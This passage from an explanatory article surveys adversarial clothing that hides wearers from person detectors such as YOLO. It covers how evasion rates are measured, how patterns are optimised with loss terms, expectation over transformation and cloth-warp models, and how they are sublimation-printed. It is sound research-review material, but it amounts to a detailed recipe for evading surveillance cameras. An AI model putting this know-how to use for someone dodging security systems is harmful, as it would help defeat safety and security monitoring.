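# Clothing that hides people from person detectors

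## Person detectors and what it means to evade one

Adversarial clothing carries a computed pattern that causes a person detector to miss the wearer. A person detector is a program that takes an image and draws a box around each person in it. Surveillance systems use person detectors to raise alarms, and self-driving cars use them to find pedestrians. The word "adversarial" comes from machine-learning research, where an adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Research groups have built such garments since 2020, and a few fashion labels sell their own.

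People can still see the wearer. Whether the clothing works depends on what the detector outputs and what the testers chose to count as evasion.

### From an image to a reported person

Much of the early work attacked a detector called YOLOv2, which Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) describe in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. The network reduces an image to a grid with one thirty-second of the original resolution, so a picture 416 pixels square becomes 13 by 13 cells. Each cell yields five candidate boxes, or 845 for the whole picture, and nearly all of them contain nothing in particular. For each box, the network outputs a position, a width, a height, an "objectness" score (how likely the box is to hold any object) and a class score for each kind of object it has learned to find, including "person". Objectness multiplied by the person score gives the detector's confidence, from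 0 to 1, that the box holds a person.

The program then filters the boxes in two steps, in the order *MetaDetect* (2020) describes for detectors generally. It first discards every box that scores below a chosen detection threshold. Several boxes usually remain on each person, so a second step, usually called non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. The program keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

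Duplicate removal usually measures how much two boxes overlap by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. For example, two boxes 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, one shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, share 24,000 of the 36,000 square pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.67. Duplicate removal can also delete correct boxes. *Weighted boxes fusion* (2019) shows this with a photograph of racehorses running close together, where duplicate removal at an IoU of 0.5 leaves one box and deletes the others. It can delete the boxes of people in a crowd in the same way, whatever they are wearing.

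Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 places three candidate boxes on a person in ordinary clothes, scored 0.88, 0.81 and 0.64. All three pass the threshold, duplicate removal keeps only the first, and the detector reports one person. Now suppose the same person puts on a patterned shirt that lowers the first two scores to 0.30 and 0.20 but leaves the third at 0.64. The threshold removes the first two boxes. With no stronger box left, duplicate removal keeps the third, and the detector still reports the wearer.

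A person goes unreported only when every box on them fails, so designers tend to target the strongest box. Thys and colleagues lowered the highest objectness score in the image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, minimised the largest person score over all the boxes, so the optimisation acted on whichever box was strongest at that moment.

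### Detecting a person and recognising a face

Person detection is easily confused with face recognition, but the difference matters to anyone thinking of wearing such a garment. A person detector outputs a box and a confidence score for each person it finds, without identifying them. Face recognition software compares a face with stored faces to find out whose it is.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) treats evading a detector and evading an identification system as separate tasks. A wearer evades a detector when the software does not register a human being, and evades an identification system when the software does not match them to their true identity. Researchers have used printed T-shirts for the first task and printed glasses for the second. Face detectors are also separate software from person detectors, and those of the kind in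 *Inverted Non-maximum Suppression for more Accurate and Neater Face Detection* (2023) score boxes for how likely they are to contain a face. A shirt computed to lower person scores leaves the face bare, and there is no particular reason to expect it to disturb a face detector. Nguyen and colleagues add that a system can use several cues at once, such as face and gait.

The camera still records the wearer like everyone else, and a guard watching the monitor sees a person in a strange shirt. Police can review the footage later, and anyone who has it can run it through a different detector.

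### What counts as hidden

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images in which the detector misses the wearer. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual rule for what counts as a miss. Someone draws a box by hand around the person in each image. The detector has missed the person if none of its boxes that score above the threshold has an IoU over 0.5 with the hand-drawn box.

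Two numbers in that rule are choices, and the threshold is the more obvious one. With the same shirt, photograph and detector, a wearer whose best box scores 0.62 counts as hidden at a threshold of 0.7, because the program discards the box, but as detected at 0.5, because the program keeps it.

There is no single correct threshold. A low one produces false alarms and a high one misses real people, so whoever installs a detector picks a compromise. Xu and colleagues chose 0.7 in the appendix to *Adversarial T-shirt* because both of their detectors still found more than 97% of people in normal clothing at that setting. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 0.6, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 0.5, and *Physically Realistic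 Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used 0.3. Evasion is harder at 0.3 because the garment must push the score of every box on the wearer below that number. Hu and colleagues avoided the choice by averaging the success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, but the result doesn't correspond to any actual installation.

The same score can mean different things on different detectors. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) defines a detector as "calibrated" if, for example, 60% of the boxes it scores 0.6 match an object. Detectors aren't guaranteed to be calibrated, so a threshold of 0.5 may be laxer on one than on another.

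The other choice is the IoU limit, and its effect is less intuitive because a higher limit raises the clothing's measured success rate. Suppose the detector puts a confident box around only the wearer's head and shoulders, covering the top third of the true box. The IoU is 0.33. Under the common 0.5 rule this counts as a miss, and so as a success for the clothing, even though the box would set off an alarm in a real control room. Zhou and colleagues set their limit at 0.1 and also tested others. In their computer-rendered tests, the same outfit's success rate rose from 87.3% at a limit of 0.01 to 96.3% at 0.5.

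The published success rates cannot be put into a single ranking. In tests with real clothes, Zhou and colleagues report 86.2% against YOLOv3, with a confidence threshold of 0.3 and an IoU limit of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues report 61.2% against YOLOv11, a much newer detector, with a confidence threshold of 0.6 and an IoU limit of 0.5. The first figure is higher despite stricter counting, but the detectors, cameras, distances and garments also differ, so the two numbers don't show which outfit would hide a given person better.

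For video, studies usually measure evasion frame by frame; *VFACamou* (2026), for example, defines the rate as the share of frames without a detection. But a person whom the detector misses in most frames may still set off an alarm in another. Zhou and colleagues therefore also counted whole clips. Only 39.6% of their real-world clips had no detection of the wearer in any frame, although the clothing and footage were the same as for the 86.2% figure.

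### Control garments, and the kinds of test

Detectors miss people in ordinary clothes too. They miss them when the light is bad, when the person is far off, when something stands in the way. To find out how much a pattern contributes, researchers need a control garment: plain or randomly patterned clothing that somebody wears in the same test. If the detector misses a person in plain clothes in 10% of images and the same person in the patterned garment in 65%, the pattern accounts for 55 percentage points. (Another way to put it: the plain garment left 90 images in every hundred where there was something to hide, and the pattern hid the wearer in 55 of those, or 61%. This assumes that the ten the detector missed anyway would still be misses.)

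Zhu and colleagues ran nearly this experiment. Five volunteers walked in front of a phone camera and a thermal camera at distances of 2 to 15 metres, indoors and outdoors, at different times of day, and the team sampled 5,220 pairs of images from the videos. On the colour images, YOLOv11 missed people 9.4% of the time in ordinary clothes, 8.8% in a random pattern, and 61.2% in the computed outfit. The computed pattern therefore raised the miss rate by about 52 percentage points over ordinary clothes. The random pattern is the more informative control, because it shows that the effect comes from this particular print and not from wearing a loud one.

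Controls do not always score so low. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) rendered a human figure in randomly generated camouflage, with no optimisation, and YOLOv5 missed it in 12.8% of images. From the side, the random camouflage reached 49.3%, while the pattern from the 2019 board reached only 26.0%. Their own outfit reached 96.1% at that angle, but random camouflage alone achieved about half of that. The main text gives no detection threshold, which makes these figures even harder to compare with those from other papers. Zhou and colleagues compare their clothes with four earlier computed patterns but include no ordinary clothing in that comparison, so there is no control score to subtract from their 86.2%.

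Wang's figures come from a digital test, one in which a computer inserts the pattern into images, either by pasting it onto photographs of people or by dressing a three-dimensional model in it. In a physical test, people put on a real printed garment and researchers film them. The gap between the two can be large. On YOLOv11, Zhu and colleagues' colour results were:

| Clothing | Missed in the digital test | Missed in the physical test |
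|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or plain | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| Random pattern | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| Computed pattern | 98.8% | 61.2% |

Real filming makes the pattern weaker, and it also makes the detector worse at finding people in general. A near-perfect digital score without a physical test therefore measures how well the design works digitally, but is little evidence of how well the shirt would work.

Attacks also differ in what the designer knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the designer has the detector itself, including its internal weights, and can compute how each change of colour in the pattern would change the scores. In a black-box attack, the designer cannot see inside the detector. A common approach is then to design the pattern on a different detector and hope that it also works on the target, an effect researchers call transfer. *VFACamou* designed a texture on Faster R-CNN,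 another widely used detector, filmed the printed version outdoors and ran the footage through several detectors. Someone who wears such a garment past a shop camera nearly always faces a black-box detector, since they will not know which detector is running or at what threshold.

### From a cardboard square to whole outfits

Clothing that hides people from detectors developed from a patch printed on cardboard. In 2019, Thys and colleagues held a computed image about 40 centimetres square in front of the body and found that YOLOv2 often stopped detecting the person behind it. In the digital test, at a threshold of 0.4, the detector found 87.14% of people with a square of random noise pasted on them, but only 26.46% of people with the computed patch. The researchers suggested that the same technique, combined with a good simulation of clothing, could produce a T-shirt with the same effect.

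Xu and colleagues made the T-shirt a year later, and the simulation greatly improved the results. The 2019 pattern, printed on a shirt and worn by a moving person, succeeded 18% of the time. Their pattern, which accounted for how cloth wrinkles, succeeded 57% of the time against the same detector.

A print on the chest still does little when the wearer turns around. In 2022 Hu and colleagues covered polyester fabric with a repeating pattern, and a tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from it. The amount of coverage mattered. Averaged over nine thresholds, the dress hid its wearer in 89.3% of images, the T-shirt in 77.1% and the skirt in 28.7%, compared with 9.2% for clothing in random colours. Later groups made complete outfits, such as Zhou and colleagues' shirt, trousers and hat, and some tried to make the print pass for normal camouflage or for something a shop might stock.

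Ink has little effect on a thermal camera, which forms its picture from heat. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues designed clothing for both visible-light and thermal cameras. They divided the fabric into squares 25 millimetres wide and either printed each square or covered it with thin aluminium film. On thermal images, YOLOv11 missed people wearing this clothing 64.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% for people in ordinary clothes.

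## How a pattern that hides a person is computed and printed

Engineers train a person detector by showing it labelled photographs and adjusting its internal weights until its boxes match the labels. A designer can compute a pattern that defeats the detector by a similar method, holding the weights fixed and adjusting part of the photograph instead. The calculation uses the weights, so the designer needs access to them, which is called white-box access. Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 this way with their cardboard square, and later groups have mostly extended their procedure.

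### The procedure

1. Run the detector over a collection of photographs of people and keep the boxes it draws.
2. Fill a square image with random colours.
3. Paste the square onto the middle of each person, after randomly changing its size, angle, brightness and contrast and adding some noise.
4. Run the detector on the altered photographs and note the highest objectness score.
5. Calculate, for every pixel of the square, whether a little more red, green or blue would raise or lower that score.
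6. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then return to step 3 with the next photographs.

Step 5 uses backpropagation, the same calculation that engineers use to train the detector. If a little more red in one pixel would raise the highest score in a photograph, the program takes a little red out of that pixel. Changing one pixel hardly affects the score, but a square of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, and the program can change all of them at every step. Because the program must trace each pixel's effect all the way to the score, the pasting and the random changes must also be differentiable.

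Nobody has to label the photographs, because the detector supplies its own boxes in step 1. Thys and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore use footage from the place they want to enter. They presume, but did not test, that a pattern made for one scene would work better there than a general one. Their own photographs came from Inria, a collection of full-length pedestrians. They avoided larger collections such as MS COCO, where a lone hand can count as a person and there is no consistent place to put the square.

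### The formula

The program does not lower the detector's score alone. It minimises a sum of three terms, which engineers call a loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The last term, $L_{obj}$, is the highest objectness score from step 4. It is the only term that depends on the detector, and without it a square of one printable colour would minimise the loss.

The middle term is the total variation, which measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours below and to the right:

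$$L_{tv} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{d^2 + r^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference in value between a pixel and the one below it, and $r$ is the difference between that pixel and the one to its right. In a plain grey area every pixel adds zero. In a fine black-and-white chequerboard, with black as 0 and white as 1, every pixel adds about 1.41. The term therefore pushes the program towards larger areas of similar colour. Without it, the pattern can fill with pixel-sized detail that works well in a computer file but is then lost. *Ti-Patch* (2024), an attack on software that rates video quality, describes this tendency in patches made without such measures, and adds that smoother patches survive image compression better. Nguyen and colleagues note that printing also loses fine detail.

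The camera loses more of the pattern's detail. If a pattern of 300 by 300 pixels is printed 30 centimetres wide, each pixel is a millimetre across. When the wearer stands far enough away for one camera pixel to cover a square centimetre of shirt, the camera averages a hundred printed pixels into one, which removes any effect that depended on the contrast between neighbouring pixels.

The first term, $L_{nps}$, is the non-printability score. Thys and colleagues took it from earlier work on printed glasses that fooled face recognition:

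$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

$P$ is the pattern and $C$ is a list of colours that a printer can produce. For each pixel in $P$, the program finds the distance to the nearest colour in $C$, then adds up these distances. Without this term, the program could rely on colours that the printer would replace with others.

The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how heavily smoothness and printability are weighted relative to evasion. Thys and colleagues chose them by trial. If they are too large, the image is smooth and printable but does not fool the detector; if they are too small, the pattern may work only on a screen. The paper reports no test with either term removed, so it does not show how much each one contributed.

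### Which score to lower

Thys and colleagues tried lowering YOLOv2's objectness score, its person score, and the product of the two. They pasted the resulting squares onto the Inria test photographs, with the same random changes as during the computation, and measured recall, the share of people that the detector still found. They chose a threshold of 0.4 based on the detector's performance on the unaltered images.

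| Square pasted on the person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Computed to lower the person score | 77.58% |
| Computed to lower objectness × person score | 39.31% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The first row is 100% by construction because the detector's own boxes were the answer key. The objectness pattern hid about 61 more people in every hundred than the random-noise control, while the person-score pattern hid only about ten more.

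The paper does not explain why lowering the person score worked so poorly, but it reports that doing so tended to make the detector report some other object instead. One pattern, computed to lower the product of the person score and the objectness score, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector classed it as one. Such a pattern may fail on a detector that was not trained to recognise teddy bears, whereas objectness is not tied to a particular class.

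*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) changed the target again, lowering the confidence of whichever box best overlapped the person's true position. Zhou and colleagues kept that target and extended it to video. They gave more weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident, because the wearer was most likely to be detected in those frames.

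### Expectation over transformation

The random changes in step 3 come from a method called expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working after a small rotation or a change of light, because the program had fitted them to one exact view. The remedy is to optimise the average result over many views. For a pattern meant to hide a person, this means finding

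$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,[\,S(t(p))\,]$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $t$ is one random combination of size, angle, light and so on, $T$ is the range from which the program draws those combinations, $S$ is the detector's score for the resulting photograph, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. Nobody can calculate the average over every possible view, so the program draws a few new combinations at each step and lowers the score for those. Over thousands of steps, a change that helps in only one view tends to cancel out, while a change that helps in most views accumulates.

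Athalye and colleagues demonstrated the method on image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. They computed a surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle and photographed the turtle 100 times from different positions. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 of the photographs. It also called a baseball an espresso in 59 out of 100 photographs, as the baseball's pattern was designed to make it do. Their formula also penalised visible differences from an ordinary turtle. Clothing designers can replace that penalty with terms that favour smooth, printable patterns, since a shirt may look like almost anything.

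The method does not guarantee that a pattern will work outside the chosen range. Thys and colleagues rotated their square by up to 20 degrees each way, so the optimisation did not cover a square tilted by 45 degrees. Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of changes a pattern must survive, the more strongly it has to alter the object. They also point out that for some ranges no pattern exists, for example when the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value.

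The underlying idea is still the one from 2017, but much of the progress since 2019 has come from choosing more realistic ranges of variation. Zhou and colleagues varied the camera's direction and height, the lighting, the background, and the stiffness and weight of the cloth. In 2023, Hu and colleagues sampled more often the camera angles at which the detector was still confident. *AdvTiles*, the newest of these designs (August 2026), renders the wearer with 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a figure out of many small translucent blobs, and varies the viewpoint, scale, light and background.

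### Colours that do not survive printing

A screen makes colours by adding light, while a printer lays down inks or dyes that absorb it. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that a printer can reproduce only part of the range of colours that a computer file can describe. The colours it misses are mostly strongly saturated ones, such as the vivid greens and blues of a bright screen. The printing software replaces them with colours at the edge of the printer's range.

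Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much colours change when printed. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each square with the colour they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is just visible to the eye. Average colour strength fell from 60.1 to 32.7, or about 46%. Their prints were decals for vehicle roofs, so the exact figures do not carry over to polyester, but any textile printer also has a limited colour range.

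Tests on actual shirts are less precise. *DOEPatch* (2023) describes a pattern computed with the printability score and printed 30 centimetres square on a white cotton T-shirt. The hues in the file and on the shirt had a similarity of about 0.82, and the paper concludes that the score greatly reduced the colour loss. But a washed-out red can have the same hue as a vivid one, so this comparison would miss the kind of loss that Shrestha and colleagues measured.

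The printability score is the oldest of several ways designers deal with the problem, and it has known weaknesses. Shrestha and colleagues note that most groups calculate it from a generic list of colours instead of the colours their own printer can produce. Xu and colleagues found it hard to choose the right factor for the score, and its abrupt switches from one nearest colour to another made the optimisation harder. The score may also make patterns less effective. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports that printed patches meant to make a detector see a stop sign never raised its confidence to 0.5, and attributes this to the narrower choice of colours.

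Xu and colleagues replaced the score with a prediction of how each colour would print. They printed 960 coloured cells on a T-shirt, compared each with its original, and fitted a quadratic formula that converts a colour in the file into the colour that appears on the cloth. In the simulation, they applied this formula to the pattern before passing it to the detector. A pure red that would print as dull brick therefore reached the detector as brick, and the program could test whether brick helped to hide the person. Hu and colleagues did the same in 2023 with 729 colours, which they printed on cloth and photographed. They fitted the formula to half of the colours and checked it on the other half, and a polynomial of degree six gave the smallest error. A formula fitted to photographs also depends on the camera and lighting used, so a different camera may shift the colours again.

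A third approach restricts the design to printable colours from the start. Zhou and colleagues took six main colours from product photographs of ordinary garments and converted each one to printer inks and back, using the colour profiles in printing software. The conversion replaces any unprintable colour with a printable one. The program could then mix only these six, so the loss needed no printability term. *Ti-Patch* restricts colour further, with black-and-white versions that print with less distortion.

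Athalye and colleagues instead treated colour error as one more random change. For their 3D prints, which varied from one to the next, they shifted each colour channel by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. This method suits a designer who cannot measure the printer in advance, though Athalye's team expected that a more exact model of the printer would have let them use a less visible pattern.

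The decal experiment by Shrestha and colleagues suggests that using fewer colours does not always weaken a pattern. They computed two patterns with identical settings, one using an evenly spaced set of screen colours and one using only colours they had measured from the printer. Against six programs that label every pixel of an image, the printable pattern was clearly better on three. It was worse on a seventh program, which takes its instructions as text, and on two of four object detectors. The detector results are weak evidence either way, because neither pattern beat a plain decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points on any of them. Further tests showed that the particular hues available mattered more than their number or strength.

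Accurate colour printing removes only part of the difference between a patch's performance on a computer and in the street. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) tested patches printed on ordinary paper and found that they looked less saturated through the camera and that the result depended heavily on the brightness of the scene and the position of the patch. A simple digital imitation of the printed patch performed about as well as the original file, so it did not reproduce what the researchers saw with real prints.

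### From paper to polyester

Zhou and colleagues made their outfits by sublimation printing. They coloured the cloth first and cut it afterwards:

1. A printer puts the pattern on special transfer paper.
2. A heat press holds the paper against polyester. The heat turns the dye to gas, which enters the fibres and colours them from within.
3. A tailor cuts the coloured fabric and sews it into a shirt and trousers.

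They pressed the hat's pattern directly onto a blank white hat. Sublimation dyes are transparent and the process has no white ink, so the white parts of a design are bare cloth, and dark fabric would spoil the colours. The dyes also hold poorly on cotton. Printing the fabric before sewing it lets the pattern reach the seams, which is difficult on a finished T-shirt.

The pieces must also be printed at the right size. Hu and colleagues designed their 2023 clothes in tailoring software that stores each garment as the flat pieces of cloth a tailor would sew together. Distances on the computer's pattern therefore match distances on the fabric, and the team could print the pieces without changing them.

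### Why a flat board is an easy case

A rigid board stays flat, so the camera always sees a square in perspective, and the positions of its four corners determine where every other point appears. Randomly resizing and rotating the pattern imitates this fairly well, but it can't reproduce the wrinkles in a shirt, which folds differently with every step the wearer takes.

The person holding the board also helps by keeping it flat, facing the camera and in the middle of the body. In the pasted photographs, Thys and colleagues found that the pattern failed mainly when it was off-centre, because the program had been trained with it only in the centre. When they filmed a printed copy, the holder again had to keep it in the right place. People wearing a shirt don't usually adjust it for the camera. If the wearer stands behind a shop counter, the detector's box covers only the upper body, and a print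 on the stomach ends up at the bottom edge of the box or out of sight.

The evidence that the board works is also weaker than the recall table suggests, because every figure in that table comes from images with the pattern pasted in. Thys and colleagues judged the video footage of the real board by eye, without counting frames, and wrote that it seemed to work quite well. They also reported that their patterns did not transfer well to detectors with a very different design, such as Faster R-CNN. For future work they proposed putting the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a person, so that the simulation could include the shape of the body as well as the angle of a square.

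## How moving fabric distorts a pattern

A print on a T-shirt changes shape whenever the wearer moves. Raising an arm pulls the cloth tight from the armpit and stretches the print diagonally. Sitting down gathers the front of the shirt into folds, and each fold hides a strip of the print and brings the parts on either side closer together. The two sides of a fold also face different ways, so one may be bright while the other is in shadow.

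The random changes that suit a pattern on a flat board do not reproduce how moving fabric distorts it. Resizing, rotation and perspective keep straight lines straight, whereas a crease bends the lines that cross it. Changes to noise, brightness and contrast do not move any part of the picture.

Xu and colleagues dealt with the problem by measuring how a real shirt deforms and building the measurements into the optimisation.

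### Filming a checkerboard

Researchers printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving around in it. They recorded 40 clips of 5 to 10 seconds, or 2,003 frames, in an office, an elevator, a hallway and on two streets. They used 30 clips to design the pattern meant to hide the wearer and ten to test it digitally. Camera-calibration software can find the points where a checkerboard's squares meet, and on this shirt it usually found all 128, in a grid of 8 by 16. Each point marks a fixed place on the cloth, so comparing two frames shows how far each part of the shirt has moved.

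Some of that movement comes from the wearer walking across the picture, not from the cloth. To remove it, the researchers marked four corners of the shirt by hand in each frame and used them to line the frames up, as if the shirt were a flat board. The software also missed some points in some frames. It matched the rest by pairing each point with the nearest one in the other frame, and dropped pairs that were too far apart. The remaining displacement between paired points comes mostly from bending and stretching.

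The camera cannot see points deep inside a fold, so the method records the cloth around a deep fold better than the fold itself.

### The thin plate spline

The measurements give the displacement of at most 128 points, but the program has to move every pixel of the pattern. It fills in the rest with a thin plate spline (TPS), a formula named after the smooth shape that a thin metal sheet takes when someone bends it at a few points. The formula applies separately to horizontal and vertical movement. For a pixel $p$ at position $(x, y)$, the displacement in one direction is

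$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 y + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \, U(\lVert p_i - p \rVert), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

The control points $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the checkerboard corners. The terms with $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ shift, stretch or tilt the whole picture evenly. The sum adds the bending, and each control point contributes according to its weight $c_i$ and its distance from the pixel.

To find the weights, the program solves a set of linear equations:

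$$\begin{bmatrix} K & P \\ P^T & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} c \\ a \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \hat{\Delta} \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

$K$ holds the value of $U$ for every pair of control points, each row of $P$ is $[1, x_i, y_i]$, and $\hat{\Delta}$ lists the measured displacements. The upper rows make the formula reproduce every measured displacement exactly. The lower rows make the bending weights sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by $x_i$ or $y_i$, so the $a$ terms account for any overall shift or stretch.

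A small case can be worked by hand. Take a print 20 centimetres square with five control points, the four corners and the centre. The wearer twists slightly, so that the centre moves 3 centimetres to the right and the corners stay put. Measure positions in units of 10 centimetres, with the centre at $(0, 0)$ and the corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. By symmetry $a_1$ and $a_2$ are zero and the four corners share one weight, $c$. The weights must sum to zero, so the centre's weight is $-4c$. With natural logarithms, $U$ is $\ln 2$ between the centre and a corner, $4 \ln 2$ between neighbouring corners and $12 \ln 2$ between opposite ones. That leaves two equations:

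$$\text{corner: } a_0 + 16c \ln 2 = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{centre: } a_0 + 4c \ln 2 = 3$$

The solution is $a_0 = 4$ and $c \approx -0.36$, which makes the centre's weight about 1.44. Now consider the middle of the right edge, at $(1, 0)$. It lies at distance 1 from the centre and from the two nearer corners, and $U(1) = 0$, so these contribute nothing. The two far corners are $\sqrt{5}$ away, where $U$ is about 4.02. The point therefore moves by $4 - 2 \times 0.36 \times 4.02$, or about 1.1 centimetres. The same calculation along the horizontal line through the centre gives:

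| Original position, right of centre | Moves right by | New position |
|---|---|---|
| −10 cm | 1.1 cm | −8.9 cm |
| −5 cm | 2.3 cm | −2.7 cm |
| 0 cm | 3.0 cm | 3.0 cm |
| 5 cm | 2.3 cm | 7.3 cm |
| 10 cm | 1.1 cm | 11.1 cm |

Along this line the left half of the print has stretched from 10 centimetres to 11.9, and the right half has shrunk to 8.1. The four corners have not moved, so a program that can model only flat changes would treat the print as undistorted.

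### From the warps to a T-shirt

At each step of the optimisation, the program adds a little noise to the pattern, bends it with one of the warps and converts its colours to those the printer would produce. It then places the result on the shirt area of a video frame. Next, it applies the usual random changes to the region around the person, including blurring and rescaling to between half and double size, and finally it changes the brightness of the scene. The warp is one more of the random variations that expectation over transformation averages over.

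The program tries to lower the highest person score in the frame, with two refinements that Xu and colleagues describe in their appendix. It uses only boxes that overlap the wearer by more than a set amount, and lowering a score below a set minimum doesn't count as an improvement. The program therefore works on boxes that the detector might report instead of lowering scores that are already low.

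The researchers printed the finished pattern on a white T-shirt and filmed 24 new clips (928 frames) with an iPhone X. Two or three people walked side by side or at different distances from the camera, and one of them wore the shirt. Some clips showed locations and people that were not in the footage used to design the pattern. Both detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, ran at a threshold of 0.7. In the digital test, a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found the companion in normal clothes, which excluded frames where the detector was failing in general.

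For comparison, the team made two other shirts. It made the first with the same procedure but without the warps. For the second, it ran the 2019 code of Thys and colleagues on its own footage and printed the resulting pattern at the same size.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
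| New method without warps | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method with warps | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The middle row shows that the warps that model cloth account for only about half of the improvement from 18% to 57% on real footage. The rest comes from other differences between the two programs, such as the colour model, which the paper does not separate. Still, the warps add 20 percentage points on YOLOv2 and 21 on Faster R-CNN, a large gain from a single change, and both the physical and digital tests show an improvement.

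The warps raised success on YOLOv2 from 39% to 64% indoors and from 34% to 59% in new locations, but only from 36% to 47% on the outdoor clips. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker outdoor results to greater variation in conditions such as light.

### Smoothness and the camera

The T-shirt program also includes the total variation term, and its designers had to choose how much weight to give it. In their supplement Xu et al. report what happened on YOLOv2 with three weights for this term:

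| Smoothness weight | Digital success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 74% | 57% |
| 5 | 69% | 55% |

The lowest weight, 1, gave the best pattern on the computer and the worst in the physical test. The supplement's explanation is that a real camera may not capture the pattern's sharp detail. The team chose 3, which scored six points higher than 1 in the physical test, so the right weight can only be found by printing shirts and filming them. The three physical results are close, though, and the difference between 57% and 55% may well be chance.

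### Poses, hands and other people

Further filming with five people who had not appeared in the earlier footage showed where the warps helped and where they did not. The camera faced the wearer directly from 1 to 2 metres away, which is about the most favourable view possible.

| Pose | Without warps | With warps |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 27% | 53% |
| Sitting | 26% | 32% |
| Running in place | 52% | 63% |

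The shirt gave a seated wearer almost no protection. The supplement links the difficult postures to body parts or deep folds covering the print, and it shows the shirt failing when a hand hides much of the pattern. The recorded warps may also have been unsuitable for sitting, because the clips used to design the pattern showed people in motion. The shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees off centre and 4 metres away, but success fell sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the print begins to move out of the camera's view.

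The effect of other people in view is less clear. VentureBeat, reporting on an early preprint with slightly higher results (79% digital and 63% physical), wrote that "With two or more people, the success rate drops." Neither the preprint nor the published paper contains such a comparison. The reporter may have misread the lower results for a single shirt that had to fool two detectors at once. The 57% itself comes from a physical test that the team filmed with two or three people in each scene.

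The published paper includes tests in busier places. The shirt succeeded in 73% of frames in an office with people moving around, 65% in a parking lot and 54% at a crowded crossroad. Xu and colleagues call clutter and crowds "probably the least of a concern". The crowd may not explain the lower result at the crossroad, because the light and distance also differed from the office. Nobody filmed the same place with and without a crowd. In these three scenes, the warps added 4, 12 and 3 percentage points, far less than in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain why.

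### Drawing creases by formula

Recording how fabric warps takes a checkerboard shirt, a day of filming and some marking by hand. *DAP* ("Dynamic Adversarial Patch"; Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaces the footage with a formula that generates random creases. The goal was a chest print that looked like an ordinary picture, such as a dog, and still hid the wearer when the shirt creased.

For each crease the program picks a random point $(x_0, y_0)$ on the patch and a short arrow, or vector, that gives the crease's direction. Every other point then slides along that direction by the length of the arrow times a multiplier:

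$$m(x, y) = 1 - \frac{\sin^2\theta \, [(x - x_0)^2 + (y - y_0)^2]}{\text{width}^2 + \text{height}^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the arrow and the line from $(x_0, y_0)$ to the point. The numerator is the square of the point's distance from the crease line. Points on the crease move by the full length of the arrow, and points further away move less.

The displacement falls off slowly with distance from the crease. On a patch 20 centimetres square, a point 10 centimetres from the crease has a multiplier of $1 - 100/800$, or 0.875. If points on the crease slide 2 centimetres, that point slides 1.75. One such crease mostly shifts the whole patch and skews it a little, so it distorts the pattern less than a real fold would. Several creases distort it more because their displacements add up.

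The team tested the patch digitally on the Inria pedestrian photographs, with and without random creases and other changes. They compared it with a natural-looking patch from 2021, made by an image generator without any model of creases. They measured mean average precision, which rises as a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms, so a lower figure means a more effective patch.

| Detector | 2021 patch, unaltered | 2021 patch, creased | DAP, unaltered | DAP, creased |
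|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 34.9% | 77.4% | 32.6% | 37.7% |
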